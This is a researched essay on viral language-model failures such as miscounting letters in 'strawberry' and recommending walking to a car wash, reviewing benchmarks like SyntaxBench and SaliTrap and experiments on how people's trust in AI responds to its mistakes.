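Some readers told Healy to word his prompt better. He replied that a company that sells a "PhD level genius expert" can't complain when people notice it bungling trivial tasks. That is a fair reply to the advertising, but his student's result is still a reason not to treat the conversation as GPT-5's typical answer.

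In December 2025, Dataconomy (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 again counted two r's in "strawberry". This might be a regression, or the result of a different mode or an unlucky run. On April 28, 2026, ChatGPT's official account celebrated a correct answer with the words "at long last". Within hours, a user posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT found one r in "cranberry", which has three. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s …’ test* (2026) then tested both words on GPT-5.5, which got "strawberry" right but counted two r's in "cranberry".

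Shrivastava reports in *Google AI Overviews draws criticism after failing to spell basic words* that, a month later, Google's AI Overviews counted two p's in "Google" and one r in "poop". Google called counting letters within words a known challenge for language models and said it was working on a fix.

| Date | Product or model | Mode | Result | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | ChatGPT, version unclear | Quick answer | "strawberry" wrong | Yes, by a second user |
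| August 2024 | ChatGPT, version unclear | Quick answer | "strawberry" wrong | Yes, by a blogger |
| September 2024 | GPT-4o | Quick answer | "strawberry" wrong | Others using ChatGPT got the same answer |
| Late 2024 | o1-preview | Extended reasoning | "strawberry" right | Unclear |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Chosen by the system | "blueberry" wrong | Yes, but one student got it right |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Unclear | "strawberry" wrong | Unclear |
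| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Unclear | "strawberry" right, "cranberry" wrong | Another ChatGPT user also got "cranberry" wrong |
| May 2026 | Google AI Overviews | Search summary | "Google" wrong | Users found similar errors in other words |
| September 2026 | GPT-Live-1 | Voice | "seventeen" wrong | Several times in one conversation |
| November 2026 | AI tutor, model unnamed | Voice with an animated face | "seventeen" wrong | Several times in one conversation |

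Most of these failures come from quick answers, voice modes and search summaries, where developers want replies to be fast and cheap. None clearly involves a frontier model that had taken time to reason.

### Three ways a failure can disappear

A later model may get "strawberry" right because it has learned the answer for that word, because it has become better at spelling and counting in general, or because it gets around the weakness by writing out the letters or running a short program. A program works on the actual characters, so it counts them exactly as long as the model copies the word correctly. Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* (December 2024) described a conversation in which ChatGPT miscounted letters in a sentence, then displayed a line of code that would have counted the e's correctly.

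These explanations predict the same answer for "strawberry" but different answers elsewhere.

| Test | If the model learned the famous answer | If its general skill improved | If it uses code or written-out steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "strawberry" | Right | Right | Right |
| Rare words | As bad as before | Mostly right | Mostly right |
| "strawberrry", with an extra r | "Three", which is wrong | Mostly right | Mostly right |
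| Rare words, with an immediate answer and no tools | As bad as before | Mostly right | As bad as before |

GPT-5's chat model fits the first explanation. It was perfect on "strawberry" and poor on "blueberry", which should be easier because the letter occurs only twice. GPT-5.5's results on "cranberry" also fit, but they come from far fewer runs. TechRadar suspects that OpenAI hard-coded the answer, but a model could also have learned it from the many web pages that discuss the question.

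Adding an extra r to "strawberry" makes the memorised answer of three wrong. In *How many rs in strawberrry*, a thread on Google's developer forum, GPT-4o and its smaller version both answered three. The reasoning model o3-mini listed the letters and correctly answered four. Another answer also listed the letters but left out the extra r. Each result comes from a single run.

Invented strings rule out memorized answers more thoroughly. *SubTokenTest* (2026) replaces each word with a random string of the same length, using lowercase letters in one version and symbols in another. A third version swaps most characters for lookalikes from other alphabets. But Larni and colleagues found that strings of random letters are often easier than English words, because they split into shorter tokens. A model could therefore pass on invented strings and still fail on ordinary words, so a tester needs rare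 real words too.

Other languages help for the same reason, provided the tester remembers that a tokenizer may split their words differently. The German word "Dampfschifffahrt" (steamship journey) has three f's in a row, and a model that relies on the usual double f will miscount them.

The correct count is usually one, two or three, whatever words the tester chooses, so a guess is right about a third of the time. Guessing would produce five right answers in a row about once in 243 attempts.

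### What the newest benchmark found

*SyntaxBench* can separate general skill from the other two explanations because half of its counting strings are random and some models had to answer without extended reasoning. Three versions of Qwen3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took the test this way, with four worked examples in the prompt. The 2-billion-parameter version gave the right length for 69.8% of the strings, the 9-billion version for 88.0%, and the 27-billion version for 95.8%. Neither memorised answers nor long written calculations can explain that improvement, so the larger models were better at the task itself.

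Datta and colleagues found no such benefit when they compared models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used older models and asked for the count of one letter instead of the total length, so the two results don't conflict. But the difference is a good reason not to treat counting characters as a single skill.

The other tasks in *SyntaxBench* confirm this. Most of the larger models were right at least 90% of the time when asked whether a word contained a given letter. When models had to find the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one string into another, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 89% and no other model exceeded 43%. When they had to extract the text between two numbered positions in a document of several hundred words, the best score was 6.75%. Most people would also find that task tedious and error-prone, so failing it is a poor example of a childish mistake, although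 a one-line program does it perfectly.

Extended reasoning didn't always help. Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 95.2% of the time without it and 88.6% with it. Larni and colleagues tested no closed models and none above 32 billion parameters, so their scores are for models much smaller than those most chatbot users encounter.

### What survived, and what a screenshot leaves out

For people who chose a reasoning model, the "strawberry" failure lasted a few months, until o1-preview. For everyone else it lasted at least into the autumn of 2024, and if Dataconomy's report is right, it was still occurring or had returned in December 2025. Other letter-counting failures have lasted longer. GPT-5.5 could count the r's in "strawberry" but not in "cranberry", and ChatGPT's voice mode failed on "seventeen" five months later. These failures have also become less common, since a model that writes out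 the letters or runs code can usually avoid them.

The "seventeen" video shows that a workaround helps only if the product uses it. The failure remained for people using voice mode, regardless of what a stronger model could do. Landymore reports that when Husk asked why his repeated objections hadn't made voice mode pass the question to a stronger model, OpenAI's employee called it a "good point".

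A screenshot that omits the version and mode is weak evidence about a product's best model. Suppose a chatbot sends 90% of letter questions to a fast model that fails one in five, and the rest to its best model, which is slower. If the slow model fails one in 1,000, the product fails 18.01% of the time. If it fails one in 20, the product fails 18.5% of the time. A failure is only about 1.03 times as likely in the second case as in the first, even before accounting for somebody's choice to post it.

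The same caution applies to reported successes. ChatGPT's "at long last" post showed that some version, in some mode, had counted the r's in one well-known test word, "strawberry". Counting the r's in "cranberry" was the better test because OpenAI hadn't chosen that word.

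## The car wash question, from viral post to controlled tests

On February 15, 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin posted four AI assistants' answers to a question. He had told them that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. Tokenization doesn't explain the error, since the question doesn't involve spelling. Over the next five months, testers put the question to dozens of models and 10,000 people, varied the accompanying instructions, and changed the facts so that walking became the right answer.

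*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News. Kévin was probably not the first to notice the mistake. Two days earlier, *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？* (柯, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, described a ChatGPT screenshot already spreading from X. In it, ChatGPT advised walking partly because the drive might get the car dirty. A Taiwanese influencer then asked ChatGPT and Gemini in Chinese. ChatGPT said to walk, while Gemini said to drive and asked whether the user planned to wash the car by telekinesis. Some readers got the right answer from ChatGPT and thought their regular conversations had trained it, though chance is a simpler explanation.

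IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes two camps. Sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all, and one wrote, "Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test." Defenders blamed the people asking, with replies such as "Stupid and unclear example." Both camps were reacting to wrong answers from four assistants, and nobody knew how often those assistants would repeat the mistake, whether other models would make it, or how many people would get the question right.

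### One try, then ten

Four days after Kévin's post, Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one service, published a larger test. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich describes giving each model the question without any other instructions and requiring it to choose "walk" or "drive" and explain why. Each model answered once, and 11 of the 53 chose to drive. Opper then asked every model the question ten more times.

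| Right answers in ten runs | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, every Llama and Mistral model |

The single run showed that the mistake was common across developers, which four screenshots could not show. The repeated runs separated models that always failed from those that had failed the single run by chance. The repeated runs also fit Sarkar's idea that a question goes viral only if models fail it reliably, because most people who tried this one would have got the wrong answer too.

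The models were right 21% of the time on the first run and 20% of the time on the next ten. Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse" with ten runs, but only the standard changed, from one right answer to ten in a row. Accuracy did fall to about 75% among the 11 models that had passed the first run, and it rose to about 6% among the 42 that had failed, much as regression to the mean would predict.

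One of the 11 was Perplexity's Sonar. Its first answer was to drive, on the grounds that walking burns calories, replacing them takes energy, and driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less. All ten repeat answers gave the same argument but concluded that the user should walk. The first answer was correct, but it isn't evidence of common sense.

Ten runs are a small sample. A model that is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of scoring ten out of ten, and one that is right 20% of the time has the same chance of scoring zero. So a few of the 33 models that scored zero might have succeeded in a longer test, and Wunderlich goes too far when he says the correct answer "isn't accessible" to them. GPT-5.2 was one of the 33, yet in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, an undated poll of six models, it chose to drive because the car has to be at the car wash. The two set-ups may have differed.

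Opper also has a commercial interest in these results, because its article ends by recommending "context engineering", which the company sells, as a remedy for such failures. But anyone can download the data from every run and check the totals.

### How people answered, and whether the question is fair

The most common objection Opper heard was that people would fail too. To test this, it had the survey company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question, with the same two options and no extra context, and 71.5% said drive.

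That is a clear majority, but more than a quarter of people made a mistake that others had treated as proof of stupidity. Careless clicking probably doesn't explain all of these errors. If everyone who read the question said drive, 57% of the respondents would have had to click at random to produce this result. Some people must have seen a short distance and thought of walking, as the models seem to do.

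Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, with seven right answers out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person, but the human and model scores measure different things. Each person answered once, so 71.5% is the share of people who got it right. Someone who realises that the car has to be there would presumably answer correctly every time, whereas GPT-5's answer varied from run to run. The article also says that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but seven models scored above 71.5%, so the correct number is 46.

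Defenders of the models can cite the other 28.5% as evidence that the question is ambiguous. The car might already be at the car wash, or the user might want to walk over and check the queue. *The Car Wash Test*, by thinkingaides, counters this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. If the user mentions nothing unusual, the listener should assume that the user is with the car, that it runs, and that the user wants it washed.

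The models' explanations are better evidence against the defence that the question is ambiguous. A model that assumed the car was already at the car wash could have stated that assumption, but the wrong answers in Opper's test justified walking on the grounds that it saves fuel and helps the environment. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go into the wash anyway, but still recommended walking.

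### The same model at 0% and 100%

Jo, an independent researcher, noticed that InterviewMate, a program for coaching people through job interviews, got the question right when ordinary chatbots didn't. To find out why, Jo changed the distance in the question from 50 metres to 100 and ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 20 times with each of six sets of instructions.

| Instructions before the question | Right answers out of 20 |
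|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user and the car | 6 |
| Adviser, plus four reasoning steps | 17 |
| Adviser, steps and facts | 19 |
| Adviser, steps, facts and further background | 20 |

The four steps come from a method for answering interview questions and required the model to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. With the steps alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and in terms of the person in the three failures. Because a language model builds on the text it has already written, naming the car early made it more likely to recommend driving.

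One of the facts about the user was that the car, a Honda Civic, was parked in the driveway. This ruled out its already being at the car wash, but Sonnet 4.5 still recommended walking in 14 of 20 runs, so ambiguity can't explain most of its failures. Jo also ranks how much the facts and the further background each added on top of the steps, but those comparisons rest on two runs and one run, too few to be meaningful.

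The steps worked much less well in a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the prompt contained little besides the steps, the model was right in all 20 runs, and later in 100 out of 100. With the same steps inside InterviewMate's current instructions, which were more than 60 lines long, it was never right with one user profile and right 30% of the time with another. Jo blames directions such as "Lead with specifics" for encouraging the model to answer before it reasons. In one run it wrote "Short answer: Walk." and then went through the steps, correctly noting that the car had to be at the car wash.

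This explanation is plausible, but the long prompt also told the model to act as a job candidate and added many other rules, and Jo didn't remove them one at a time. The two studies do show that "Claude" has no single failure rate on this question, since a critic could truthfully report 0% correct answers and Anthropic 100%. Chat apps add their own hidden instructions, so their results may also differ from those of a tester who sends only the question.

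### Changing one fact

Driving is the right answer in all these tests, so a model could score 100% out of a habit of recommending the car, without working out that the car has to be there. To check for this, a tester can ask whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card. Only a model that considers whether the car is needed will switch to walking.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 paired tests. The two versions in each pair differ by a single fact, which determines whether an unstated requirement applies. In one pair, the user has to move a couch in the first version and a lamp in the second, and only the couch is too heavy to carry. The model chooses between a cautious option, which is right if the requirement applies, and a tempting one, which is right if it doesn't.

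Two probabilities then describe how a model behaves. The first, p_A, is how often it chooses the cautious option when the requirement applies. The second, p_R, is how often it chooses the same option when the edit has removed the requirement. Selectivity is the difference between them:

S = p_A − p_R

Selectivity is the rate at which a model chooses the cautious option when it is needed, minus the rate at which it does so when it isn't. A model that always follows the relevant fact scores 1, while one that always chooses the cautious option, or chooses between two options at random, scores 0. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option every time it was needed and 18% of the time when it wasn't, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. The selectivity of human raters, calculated from rounded figures, is 0.96 − 0.10 = 0.86.

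| | p_A | p_R | S, from unrounded figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

A conventional test, which would measure only p_A, would have ranked Opus 4.6 first among the ten models, but it ranked fourth on selectivity. It usually chose the cautious option in both versions of 19 of the 100 pairs, and there were no pairs in which it usually missed a requirement that applied. All ten models were more likely to apply an absent requirement than to overlook a real one, so tests made up only of questions like the original overstate how well they all perform.

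The human figures are also inflated, because Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of its five raters agreed on the right answer to each version. This rule guaranteed the raters a selectivity of at least 0.6. The raters were also trained annotators, who were probably more careful than Rapidata's 10,000 respondents.

The car wash scenario isn't among the final 100 because it failed the raters' checks, even after one rewrite. The raters may have disagreed about the answer, but a scenario could also fail because one of its versions sounded unnatural or left them unsure, so the failure isn't strong support for the ambiguity objection.

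### When the object has to be there

The car wash question dropped out, but similar questions remained, and models got these wrong most often. In 16 of the pairs, the hidden requirement is that some object must be at the destination. On the versions where this requirement applied, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for other kinds of requirement, such as a shop being open. Llama 4 Scout chose correctly 28% of the time and GPT-5.4 47%, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

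When the requirement was absent, however, models chose the needlessly cautious option about as often in these pairs as in the others. The viral question therefore revealed a real weakness in noticing the object that has to make the trip, but it is a poor guide to how models handle hidden requirements in general.

Li and colleagues asked seven open models whether to walk or drive to a car wash between 10 metres and 100 kilometres away, and did the same for a coffee shop. They measured the probability each model gave to "walk" and "drive" as its immediate answer, without letting it write anything first. All seven favoured driving more as the distance increased, much as they did for the coffee shop, whereas a model that correctly accounted for needing the car would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. Needing the car only shifted the models' preference by a roughly constant amount.

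A model that answers the car wash question correctly can be less responsive to the need for the car than one that gets it wrong. For a coffee shop 10 metres away, Qwen3-32B favoured walking by about 4,400 to 1 and GPT-OSS-120B by only about 2.5 to 1. For a car wash at the same distance, Qwen still favoured walking, by about 130 to 1, while GPT-OSS favoured driving by about 8 to 1. The need for the car shifted the odds towards driving by a factor of about 33 for Qwen and about 20 for GPT-OSS. Qwen still gave the wrong answer because it began with a much stronger preference for walking.

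GPT-OSS-120B's success was also fragile. In Opper's test, where it had to explain its choice, it was right once in ten runs.

### Fixes that only look like fixes

Jo's four steps raised the share of "drive" answers, but Jo never tested Sonnet 4.5 on a version in which walking was the right answer. The steps may have made the model better at identifying what a trip requires, or just more likely to answer "drive".

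Li and colleagues tried three similar prompts on four models, not including Sonnet 4.5. Only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity by more than chance could easily explain. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps or resources raised it by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for reaching the goal raised the share of questions it got right in all ten attempts from 66% to 75% on a looser set of 500 questions. On the paired tests, the same prompt barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy where the requirement applied and made it more cautious where it didn't, so selectivity fell by 0.04. The two sets also differ in format and marking, so pairing may not explain the whole difference in results.

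A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was missing. DeepSeek R1 then inferred requirements even in questions where they didn't apply, and its selectivity dropped from 0.84 to about 0.53. It would have seemed unaffected if it had been tested only on questions where the requirement applied.

Automatic grading can introduce the same error. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a grader and told it the hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the versions where that requirement no longer applied. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes.

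### Questions kept because a model failed them

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on its benchmark, SaliTrap. In each of the 1,145 questions, a user asks for help with an impossible plan hidden among irrelevant numbers. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon and preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. A model passes if it points out the problem and declines to produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, passing 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5% of the time, and eight models passed less than 30% of the time.

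Wu and colleagues selected and rewrote their questions to be hard for models, so these figures don't show that Opus 4.7 misses 45% of impossible requests in ordinary use. They first gave each question to a strong reasoning model. They kept the questions it failed and, when it spotted the trap, rewrote the question to hide the trap better. They then kept up to five versions of each scenario, favouring those that produced the worst failures. They say the benchmark is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are.

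As Bowman warned, a tester can make any imperfect model score zero by collecting its mistakes. Such a set can also rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a model fails only one question in 1,000, and a tester collects 1,000 questions that it always gets wrong. A second model that fails ten times as often, but on unrelated questions, would answer about 99% of those 1,000 correctly.

Bowman points out that the argument also applies to people. Annotators often disagree about language because the judgment is subjective, so a tester could collect the cases where one careful person differs from the majority, and that person would score zero. He calls absolute scores on such sets "meaningless as measures of model capabilities", but he found papers that cited such scores as evidence that language models ignore negation or struggle with numbers.

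Such a set still proves that the failures exist, gives developers examples to study, and can show what makes failures more likely. In SaliTrap, models avoided the trap less often when a question contained more irrelevant numbers, and this held within each of the four types of trap. Comparing models is riskier because the choice of filtering model can favour some over others, and Bowman treats such comparisons as a largely separate question. But a large gap between two models is probably real if neither was used for the filtering nor resembles the model that was.

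Even then, it may apply only to that kind of task. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity in the paired tests but avoided only 14.4% of SaliTrap's traps, the third-lowest score. The paired tests offer two options, one of them right, while SaliTrap requires a model to object to a request without any hint that something is wrong. Wu and colleagues collected no human data, so how many people would object is unknown.

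SaliTrap shares the original question's weakness, because every plan in it is impossible. Wu and colleagues report that telling models to first check whether a task is feasible substantially raised their scores. But a model that had merely become more likely to call any task infeasible would show the same improvement.

### Knowledge that models don't use

Several of these tests help show whether the models lack the knowledge (competence) or fail to apply it (performance). For the car wash question, the evidence mostly points to a failure to apply it. Jo followed each wrong answer by asking how the car would get washed if the user walked. With no instructions, Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself in 19 of 20 runs. The follow-up nearly reveals the answer, as Jo concedes, and "Are you sure?" would have been a fairer test. But in roughly a tenth of all the failures, the model's initial response mentioned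 that the car had to be there and still recommended walking.

Li and colleagues added a clause stating the hidden fact, such as that the couch is far too heavy to carry. For comparison, they added an irrelevant clause of similar length about the couch's fabric. The relevant clause raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant one, but made little difference for models that rarely missed the requirement. So the weaker models could often use the fact when told it, though this doesn't show that they would have recalled it on their own.

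Wu and colleagues make the strongest claim, that these failures come from suppressed rather than missing knowledge. They took cases in which four models had noticed the trap but produced the plan anyway, and asked again in three ways. When they revealed the trap, or asked about the fact alone without the task, every model answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the models had already shown that they knew something was wrong. In another 29% to 60% of answers, depending on the model, they showed no sign of noticing a problem, and Wu and colleagues didn't ask about those again. Their claim is well supported for the answers they re-examined but unproven for the rest. Still, GLM-5.1 often noticed the problem without acting on it. It did so and went along with the plan on 44% of the questions, and it avoided the trap on only 27%.

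### Later models

By the time IBM published its article, Marina Danilevsky, a scientist at the company, thought the question had stopped fooling models because the answer was all over Reddit. "It's been learned," she said. A test on May 3, 2026 suggests otherwise. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks put a slightly different version, with a dirty car and a car wash 100 feet away, to 12 families of models through their ordinary chat apps. Of 51 runs, 21 failed, and some of the others reached the answer only after a lot of text.

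Another IBM scientist, Chris Hay, had said that the models that failed were typically small or had extended reasoning switched off. The results for OpenAI's models mostly fit his explanation. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking, in the same words. With reasoning on, all of them except GPT-5.4 passed. But Qwen3.6-Plus failed with reasoning on or off, while a smaller Qwen model passed both ways.

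Products that automatically adjust how long they reason had mixed results. All three Claude models tested in this mode passed. Grok 4.3 failed in its automatic mode, the default, after thinking for two seconds, but passed in both its fast mode and its slower expert mode.

chorrocks had tested some of these products before. In April, DeepSeek R1 had reasoned its way to the right answer, decided that the question must be a riddle, and switched to walking. In May it again took the question for a riddle but kept the right answer. Mistral's app had passed in two of its three modes in March. By May the company had replaced the model, and the new one failed in two modes and asked for clarification in the third. This looks like progress at DeepSeek and backsliding at Mistral, but each result comes from one run, and Opper's repeats showed how easily a single run can go either way.

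Every model in these tests had come out by July 2026, so the results don't show how today's frontier models answer. A right answer to the original question would now be weaker evidence than it was in February, since the question may be in a newer model's training data. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own results and say that paired scoring partly corrects for it. A model that had only memorised "drive" would also wrongly tell someone to drive 50 metres to buy a gift card.

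## How people judge an AI from its mistakes

Someone who reads that a chatbot recommended walking to a car wash has to decide what else it might get wrong. An adult who didn't realize that the car has to come along probably couldn't be trusted to prepare a tax return either. Several experiments have tested whether people reason about AI in the same way, and whether mistakes that look stupid make them less willing to use it.

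### Judging a machine as if it were a person

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term "human projection" for people's habit of assuming that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for an AI.

Their model starts with an ordinary way of judging people, in which each person has a level of ability and each task a level of difficulty. Suppose a weak pupil fails an easy sum 20% of the time and a strong pupil fails it 1% of the time. A failure is then 20 times as likely from the weak pupil. On a hard problem that the weak pupil fails 90% of the time and the strong one 60%, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely from the weak pupil. Solving the hard problem is four times as likely from the strong pupil, but getting the easy sum right is only about 1.2 times as likely. Failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones are therefore the most informative results.

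Projection comes in when people apply this reasoning to a machine without knowing which tasks the machine finds hard:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. At 1, people judge the AI entirely by human standards of difficulty, and at 0 they know what is hard for the AI.

### ChatGPT and 414 maths problems

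To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people poorly predicted an AI's results. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave every problem once to ChatGPT 3.5, which answered 82% correctly, against 67% for the average person. It got about a fifth of the problems wrong at every level of difficulty.

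Participants first attempted ten of the problems themselves. Then 911 of them estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each problem correctly, and the other 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants earned a small payment for accurate estimates.

The estimates for ChatGPT averaged 80%, very close to the truth. But they fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest, when they should have stayed flat. Participants knew roughly how good ChatGPT was but were wrong about which problems it would fail. Their estimates for people fell about twice as steeply, from 85% to 30%.

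Another part of the experiment tested how a single result changes such an estimate, with 809 people judging ChatGPT and 231 judging a person. Participants estimated the chance of success on a hard problem, saw whether ChatGPT or the person had solved a different problem, and then revised their estimate. As the model predicts, failing an easy problem lowered the estimate more than failing a hard one, and solving a hard problem raised it more than solving an easy one.

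The sizes of these effects matter for viral failures, because a problem's difficulty changed people's confidence in ChatGPT less after failures than after successes. By Dreyfuss and Raux's regression estimates, confidence fell about 5 percentage points more when ChatGPT failed easy problems, which 9% of people got wrong, than when it failed hard ones, which 77% got wrong. Confidence rose about 13 points more when ChatGPT solved hard problems than when it solved easy ones, though the gap in difficulty was slightly larger. One explanation they suggest is that participants were predicting how ChatGPT would do on a hard problem, and success on another hard problem is directly relevant to that.

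A later experiment tested whether projection persists as people gain experience with an AI. Participants assigned 60 maths problems one at a time, either to an AI or to a random person, and saw each result. People were better than the AI on the easy half (78% against 66%) and much worse on the hard half (23% against 66%), so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. For some participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For others, it was presented as a "black box". At the end, 34% of the Morgan group gave every problem to the AI, compared with 15% of the black-box group, while 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group chose the best policy.

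These figures come from 117 people who were told which problems were at grade-school level and which were at high-school level. An earlier sample of 309 people who weren't told this also handed over everything less often with the black box, but didn't choose the best policy more often. Most people in both groups of the labelled sample did find the best policy, so 60 results seem to be enough to overcome a good deal of projection.

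### Useless answers from a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux then turned to Dewey, a real chatbot on ParentData, a parenting website founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey matches each question to an answer from a stock of human-checked answers, so when it fails, it usually gives sound advice on something the user didn't ask about.

Some of these failures are easier to understand than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where in the car to install one is useless, but a distracted person might give it. An answer about the best brand of baby food is just as useless and much stranger. Dreyfuss and Raux labelled about 2,200 real conversations to find pairs like this, in which two users asked the same thing and both got useless answers. Parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question that way,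 and five pairs made the final list.

Another 905 parents and parents-to-be each read five conversations. The first three contained useful answers, and the last two contained either understandable failures or strange ones. Confidence that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly fell 80% more in the group that saw strange failures than in the group that saw understandable ones, and trust fell 75% more. Participants could then choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen strange failures, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others.

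The participants had only read other people's conversations, which is similar to how most people encounter a viral failure. Choosing a link is also different from using a chatbot. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the group that saw strange failures (about six people) asked Dewey anything, compared with 3.3% of the other group (about 15). These numbers are so small that the result for actual use is fragile.

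It is unclear whether these reactions were mistaken. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that Dewey is highly accurate overall despite its strange failures, but worse chatbots might make more of them. Testing this would require comparing how often several chatbots of known quality fail in strange ways, and a similar comparison would be needed for mistakes on easy maths problems. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error, since human difficulty may be a sensible starting point for users who know little about how an AI works. Raux was less cautious in an interview for Zaino (2025), *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, saying that projection leads people to "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes".

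### An experiment that found no clear effect

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to find the same pattern in how much people would pay to use an AI. Papenmeier and colleagues (2022) had given some reason to expect this, finding that people rated a model as less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as easy.

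The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 577 American adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to branching ones with seven. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. If their bid was high enough to meet a randomly drawn price, they got to use the tool and paid that price instead of their bid. They therefore had no reason to bid anything other than what the chance was worth to them.

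More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But the type of error made little difference. Participants bid 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, and chance could easily explain the gap (p = 0.161).

| | Maths problems | Parenting chatbot | Diagram tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants judging the AI | 809 | 905 | 577 |
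| What they saw | One right or wrong answer | Three useful conversations, then two useless ones | Ten attempts with one, three or five errors |
| Which failures should hurt most | Those on problems few people fail | Those a person would be unlikely to make | Those on simple diagrams |
| Measure | Estimated chance of solving a hard problem | Confidence, trust, choice of link and later use | Bids to use the tool |
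| What was at stake | Up to 30 cents for an accurate estimate | Nothing for the choice of link | 50 cents per success, minus the price |
| Effect of such failures | Estimates fell about 5 points further | 39% chose the chatbot, against 49% | Bids about 1 cent lower, not significant |

The results for maths and diagrams may look contradictory only because the bids were too insensitive a measure. Someone who cares only about average winnings should bid 45 cents for a 90% chance of 50 cents, and 25 cents for a 50% chance. Participants who had watched the tool succeed at those rates bid 27 and 21 cents, so a difference of 40 percentage points in success moved the bids by 6 cents instead of the expected 20. At that rate, the 5-point effect from the maths experiment would move a bid by less than one cent, and Anthis and colleagues had planned their sample to detect a difference of about five cents.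 The bidding experiment is good evidence against a large effect on what people will pay, but it provides little evidence about whether there is a small effect on what they believe.

A survey in the same experiment suggests the same. Participants' general expectations of how much AI would help them fell further after failures on simple diagrams (p = 0.036). However, the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give p of about 0.07.

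Another explanation, which Anthis and colleagues suggest, is that people may not mind an odd pattern of errors if they can see it. Their participants saw ten attempts, ordered roughly by difficulty, and then a summary. Attentive participants could notice that the tool failed on simple diagrams and managed complex ones, and bid accordingly. But in the maths experiment, participants saw only one result before revising their estimate. A viral failure is more like the single maths result, since it usually arrives without a record of what the model got right.

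The tasks may also matter. A seven-box diagram takes longer to draw than a three-box one, but most adults could draw either, so failing to draw the three-box diagram may not have seemed especially stupid.

In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues found that among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five failures on simple diagrams bid less than those who saw five on complex ones. People who followed the subject more closely showed no such difference. The researchers corrected for checking many subgroups, but the result still deserves a proper test. If it holds up, projection may be strongest in people with the fewest settled expectations about AI.

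### How far a mistake spreads

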